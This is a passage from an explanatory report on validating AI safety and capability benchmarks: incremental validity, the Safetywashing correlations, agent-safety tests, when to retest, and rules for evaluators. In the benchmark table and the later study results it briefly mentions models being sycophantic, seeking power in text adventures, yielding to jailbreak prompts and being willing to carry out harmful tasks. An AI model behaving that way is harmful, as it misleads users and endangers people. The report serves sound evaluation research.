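
The story test then leaves about 69% of the variance unexplained. In an extreme example, Slater and colleagues found a positive correlation across all six models but a negative one among the four strongest.

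A proxy can still be good enough for tracking broad progress or deciding which models to test first. It can also screen out safe models if the developer allows for error. In the example, a model with a predicted score of about 65 or lower has no more than a 5% chance of exceeding 75. Models with higher predicted scores should play the full game. This works only while the relationship between the story test and the game holds, and training on the story test could break it. Sarangi and Salam's model improved greatly on one theory-of-mind dataset without improving on another.

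### What a test adds beyond a general index

A developer who already has a general capability score needs to know whether another test is worth running. Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction that a test provides beyond the information already available. For a linear prediction, the additional share of variance explained is

(r(ty) − r(tg)r(gy))² / (1 − r(tg)²)

where t is the new test, g the general index and y the outcome the developer wants to predict.

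A test's correlation with an outcome does not by itself show how useful the test is, because the test may overlap with the general index. In an invented example, the general index and a theory-of-mind test each correlate at 0.7 with success in the persuasion game. The index alone explains 49% of the variance in success. Adding the test explains another 5 percentage points if the test correlates at 0.8 with the index, or another 16 if it correlates at 0.5.

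Zhu recommends giving every new benchmark the structural and predictive tests used on the paid-work benchmarks. A benchmark that fails both probably measures only general progress.

The predictive test works only if the existing benchmarks include related ones. When they don't cover a capability, as is the case so far for forecasting, theory of mind and planning, Zhu recommends using an outside criterion. For theory of mind, this could be success in a persuasion game or accuracy in forecasting people's decisions. Few benchmark developers do enough validation. In a review of 445 benchmarks that Zhu cites, only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what their developers claimed.

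### Safetywashing and what followed

The best-known use of general capability to judge other tests comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. Their title refers to presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. They calculated a capability score from twelve standard benchmarks, using the first principal component, and correlated it with scores on safety tests. A higher score always meant greater safety. These are some of their results for conversational models:

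| Test | What a higher score means | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts designed to bypass safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful or power-seeking behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Less agreement with users for its own sake | −0.67 |
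| WMDP biosecurity | Less knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely tied to general capability. They suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to follow capability while tests of inclination may not, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it. They found negative correlations between capability and inclinations, whereas in PropensityBench the two were largely unrelated, so the relationship seems to depend on the inclination.

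They also found that, on MMLU, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a separate measure of calibration error correlated with accuracy at only 0.20. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term that depends on how often the model is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. One that is right 90% of the time but always gives 0.7 is poorly calibrated, yet it scores 0.13 (lower is better). A developer who compares models' forecasting by Brier score alone could therefore choose the one that is worse calibrated.

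Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety tests report their correlation with capability, and that researchers design tests with low correlations. The first is easier to defend. A test scored by coin flips would have no correlation with capability and no value. A high correlation can also be an important result. In biosecurity, it means that more capable models know more that could help someone cause harm. A theory of mind test whose scores closely follow general capability could be just as important for safety, although it would add little information beyond a general capability score.

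The 2024 results cover models such as Llama 3 70B, and correlations like these can change with the models tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied tests of how safely AI agents behave. One test measured how well models recognised harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. Among seven models, those better at this test also appeared more willing to carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but the pattern disappeared among 18 models (+0.02).

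Wang and colleagues also found that none of three safety tests detectably improved predictions of success on customer-service tasks beyond what MMLU and GPQA-Diamond scores provided. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so the tests may still help.

### When to test again

A developer's safety rules must specify when to repeat a test. Retesting after a rise in general capability is reasonable, but may be too late for abilities that improve suddenly. GPT-5 solved ten times as many of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks as GPT-4.1, although it scored only 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A rule requiring new planning tests every 15 ECI points could have missed most of that increase.

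Narrow training may also improve one capability without much effect on a general index. Developers should therefore retest a capability after training on it or on anything closely related, even if the index barely changes.

Performance can change even when the model stays the same. Telling GPT-4.1 to predict its opponent before acting raised its payoff in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game by about half. New instructions, longer reasoning, search tools or access to personal information are reasons to test again. The new test should cover the complete system that people will use, including any program that acts on a forecaster's answers.

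### Rules for evaluators

1. *Test the capability you care about.* General benchmark scores can help decide which models to test first, but they leave too much unexplained to show that a particular model lacks a particular ability.
2. *Include a baseline that needs no skill.* On R-Judge, where models judge whether an agent behaved unsafely, Wang and colleagues found that always answering "unsafe" scored 0.69, better than five of 21 real models. On ForecastBench, repeating the market price beat most entries.
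3. *Report different kinds of forecasting separately.* More capable models did better on some questions and worse on others, depending on the time horizon and scoring rule. Calibration should have its own score too.
4. *Use more than one format.* GPT-4o often answered differently when the same problem moved from containers of fruit to a film festival.
5. *Test with information supplied and withheld.* Against the rational target in MindGames, o3's main weakness appeared only when it had to ask for information.
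6. *Measure inclination separately from ability.* Evaluators should vary the pressure and the wording, since both changed models' choices in PropensityBench.
7. *Do not draw conclusions from a handful of models.* In Wang and colleagues' data, a quarter of random groups of seven models produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, although the correlation across all 18 was close to zero.
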